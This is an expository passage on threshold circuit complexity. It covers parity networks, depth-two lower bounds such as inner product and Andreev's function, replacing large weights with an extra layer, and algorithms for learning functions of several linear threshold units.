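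Rules with symmetry need far fewer units. For parity on n inputs, let hk be the unit that outputs +1 when there are at least k yes votes and -1 otherwise, for k from 1 to n. The alternating sum h1 - h2 + h3 - ..., minus 1 if n is even, equals +1 when the number of yes votes is odd and -1 when it is even. For n = 2 this is the XOR network. Parity on 100 inputs takes 101 units, including the output unit. *Threshold Circuits of Bounded Depth* (Hajnal, Maass and colleagues, 1993) gives a similar construction for every rule that depends only on the number of yes votes.

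Allowing errors on a few inputs removes the need for most of the units. Kane and Williams prove that a network that gets parity right on 99% of inputs needs a number of units proportional to √n. With 10,000 random votes, the number of yes votes lies between 4,871 and 5,129 about 99% of the time, so 258 counting units cover those cases.

Each counting unit takes all n votes as input, so computing exact parity on 100 inputs takes about 10,000 connections. Some of these connections are needed because the sign function discards the size of the score. A sigmoid unit instead outputs 1/(1 + e^(-score)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the score increases. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) proves that three layers of sigmoid units can compute parity with a number of connections proportional to n. One unit takes all the votes as input and outputs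 their total in compressed form, and every counting unit then takes only that number as input. In threshold networks with any fixed number of layers, the number of connections needed for parity grows faster than n.

### Why inner product needs a third layer

Adding a third layer can exponentially reduce the number of units needed. A three-layer network can compute inner product mod 2 on 100 pairs of bits with 201 units. The first layer has 100 AND units, one per pair, and the other two layers compute the parity of their outputs. Hajnal and colleagues proved that if a two-layer network computes the same function on n pairs, with weights that grow only polynomially with n, its number of units must grow almost as fast as 2^(n/2).

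The proof first shows that some first-layer unit must be correlated with the network's output f. Suppose the output unit has whole-number weights and no ties, and let W be the sum of the absolute values of its weights and threshold. Then f times the output unit's score is at least 1 on every input. Averaging over all inputs shows that for some first-layer unit h (or the constant), the average of f·h is at least 1/W in absolute value.

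But the output of an LTF with small weights is almost uncorrelated with an inner product. Call the first members of the pairs x and the second members y, and split the unit's score into a part from x and a part from y. With n = 100 pairs and whole-number weights of at most 10, the part from x takes at most 1,001 different values. For each value, the unit outputs yes on a rectangular block of inputs, which pairs all x with that value with all y whose part is large enough. By Lindsey's lemma, the inner product's yes and no answers nearly balance in every such block, with a difference of at most 2^(-n/2) of all inputs. Adding up the blocks gives an average of at most about 2,002/2^50. So W is at least 560 billion, and if the output weights are also at most 10, the first layer has more than 50 billion units.

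Hajnal and colleagues extended the exponential bound to networks with arbitrary weights in the first layer. According to Kane and Williams, Forster and colleagues later proved an exponential bound for networks with arbitrary weights in the output unit and small weights in the first layer. Neither proof covers networks with large weights in both layers.

### Trading large weights for a layer

Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov show in *Majority Gates vs. General Weighted Threshold Gates* that d + 1 layers with small weights can compute any rule that d layers with arbitrary weights can compute, with polynomially many units in both cases. In particular, two layers with small weights can replace any single LTF, even one whose weights grow faster than exponentially.

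Comparing two binary numbers shows how such a replacement can work. With 32 digits each, a single LTF needs a weight of 2,147,483,648. The rule has an exact formula. For each position i, it contains the term (xi - yi)/2 times a factor (1 + xjyj)/2 for every higher position j. Each factor is 1 if the digits at position j agree and 0 otherwise, so only the first position where the numbers differ contributes. A final term, the product of these factors over all positions, covers the case where the numbers are equal. Multiplying everything out gives a sum of products, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most 33.

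Van den Nest's lottery, which draws one voter at random in proportion to the weights, also works with these products and their coefficients. For any two numbers, the reported answer is right more often than wrong, by a margin of at least 1/33. The majority of about 97,000 independent draws is wrong on any given input with probability below 2^(-64). Since there are 2^64 inputs, some fixed list of draws gives the right majority on all of them.

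An unweighted vote of 97,000 products thus replaces the huge weights. The counting units for parity turn each product into a sum of at most 64 first-layer outputs, and the output unit can add up these sums. The result is a two-layer network with about six million units and no weight above 1. This isn't worthwhile for 64 inputs, but the number of units grows only polynomially with the length of the numbers, whereas the largest weight it replaces doubles with every digit.

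The lottery does not work for every LTF. Goldmann and colleagues consider a rule that adds up 4n numbers, each with n binary digits of +1 or -1, and outputs the sign of the total. Written as a vote of products, this LTF needs a total weight of about 2^(n/2). Two layers of small-weight threshold units still suffice, but they require a different construction.

Large weights help in some two-layer settings. Goldmann and colleagues give a rule that is the sign of a polynomial with few terms but large coefficients, and prove that no two-layer network with small weights and polynomially many units computes it.

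### Two layers with unrestricted weights

The known lower bounds are much weaker if both layers may have arbitrary weights. Until 2015, nobody could rule out that such networks can compute every function computable in exponential time using a number of units proportional to n. Kane and Williams then proved that Andreev's function, which a computer can evaluate in linear time, needs at least n^1.5 units and n^2.5 connections, up to logarithmic factors.

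Half of the inputs to Andreev's function form a table with 2^k entries. The other half form k blocks, and the parities of the blocks give the address of the entry to output. The proof fixes all but one input in each block at random. A theorem of Littlewood and Offord implies that each LTF in the first layer then becomes constant except with probability of order k/√n, so only about that fraction of the layer remains. The table can be filled so that the remaining rule is any function of the k free inputs. If it is a hardest possible function, the remaining network needs about 2^k/k² units, which is about n/(log n)². The original network must be larger by a factor of about √n/log n, so it needs about n^1.5/(log n)³ units.

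In 2016 Tamaki, and separately Alman, Chan and Williams, raised the exponent in the lower bound on the number of units from 1.5 to just below 2. In March 2026, Chen, Tal and Wang reached every exponent below 2.5 in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*. These stronger bounds are for a more complicated rule, which takes exponential time to compute even with a subroutine that solves NP problems instantly.

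Both improvements rely on a method of Ryan Williams that turns algorithms into lower bounds. The method needs only an algorithm that estimates what fraction of inputs a combination of two such networks accepts, slightly faster than trying all 2^n inputs. If small networks could compute every rule in the class, such an algorithm would solve some problems faster than the known limits on computing time allow. Chen, Tal and Wang also fix most of the inputs at random, which usually leaves fewer than n² units that are not constant. Each choice of fixed inputs leaves a different network, but these networks fall into few enough types that the algorithm can prepare a lookup table for each.

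*Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) counts connections instead of units. For a rule of similar complexity, a two-layer network with arbitrary weights needs n³ connections, up to logarithmic factors. This holds at every sufficiently large n, even for networks that are correct on only slightly more than half of inputs. Nag also checked one of the main theorems in the proof assistant Lean, taking nine earlier results as given.

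These bounds are far below what the counting argument suggests. For 100 inputs, n^2.5 is 100,000, while 2^n/n² is about 10^26. Almost every rule needs a huge two-layer network, but proving this for a particular rule is much harder. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) describes an exponential separation between two and three threshold layers with arbitrary weights as an open problem. From four layers up, the natural-proofs barrier is a known obstacle to proving lower bounds. Small four-layer threshold circuits can compute functions that appear indistinguishable from random ones, and if they are indistinguishable, the usual kind of lower-bound proof cannot work.

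### Learning rules built from several LTFs

Linear programming finds weights for a single LTF from examples, but an AND of two unknown LTFs is much harder to learn. When the AND accepts an example, the learner knows that both LTFs accepted it, but when the AND rejects an example, the learner doesn't know whether one or both LTFs rejected it, or which one.

Products of inputs do not solve this problem in general. According to Alman and colleagues, the standard technique is to write the unknown rule as a polynomial threshold function and learn its coefficients by linear programming. But Alexander Sherstov proved that the threshold degree of an AND of two LTFs can be proportional to n, so the number of products can be exponential in n.

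In 2026, Alman and colleagues gave an algorithm that learns any Boolean function of k LTFs on real-valued inputs from random examples drawn from any distribution. It runs in time 2^(√n × (log n)^O(k)) times a polynomial in 1/e, where e is the error rate. No algorithm faster than 2^(cn), for a constant c, was previously known, even for an AND of two LTFs.

For two LTFs, the algorithm looks for a region in which the first one almost always gives the same answer.

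1. It rescales the examples so that a reasonable share of them lie well away from the first LTF's hyperplane.
2. It draws a random direction and keeps only the examples that lie far out along it, on one side or the other. If the direction happens to point roughly the same way as the first LTF's weights, that LTF is almost constant on the remaining examples. The chance of such luck is about 2^(-√n), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so the algorithm makes correspondingly many attempts.
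3. If the first LTF always says yes in the region, the answers there depend only on the second, and a linear programme can learn it. If the first always says no, the answer in the region is always no.
4. Outside the region, the algorithm gives the more common answer. The resulting rule is only slightly better than a coin toss, but a standard technique called boosting combines many such rules into an accurate one.

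With more LTFs, the algorithm has to keep each one nearly constant while it restricts the examples further for the next, which is why the exponent contains a power of log n.

The gain appears only when n is large. At n = 10,000, √n is 100 and (log n)² is about 177, so their product exceeds n. With a fixed number of inputs, the guarantee may therefore be no better than the trivial one.

Learning is easier if all 2^n yes/no inputs are equally likely. *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* shows that in this case "at least k of m LTFs accept", with k at most m/2, is learnable with error e in time n^(Ck² log(m/k)/e²) for some constant C. The proof bounds how often random errors in the inputs flip the outcome, and extends known bounds for an OR of LTFs by selecting a random subset of the m LTFs. For fixed k, m and e, the time is polynomial in n, but the exponent includes a factor of 1/e², which is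 10,000 at an error rate of 1%.
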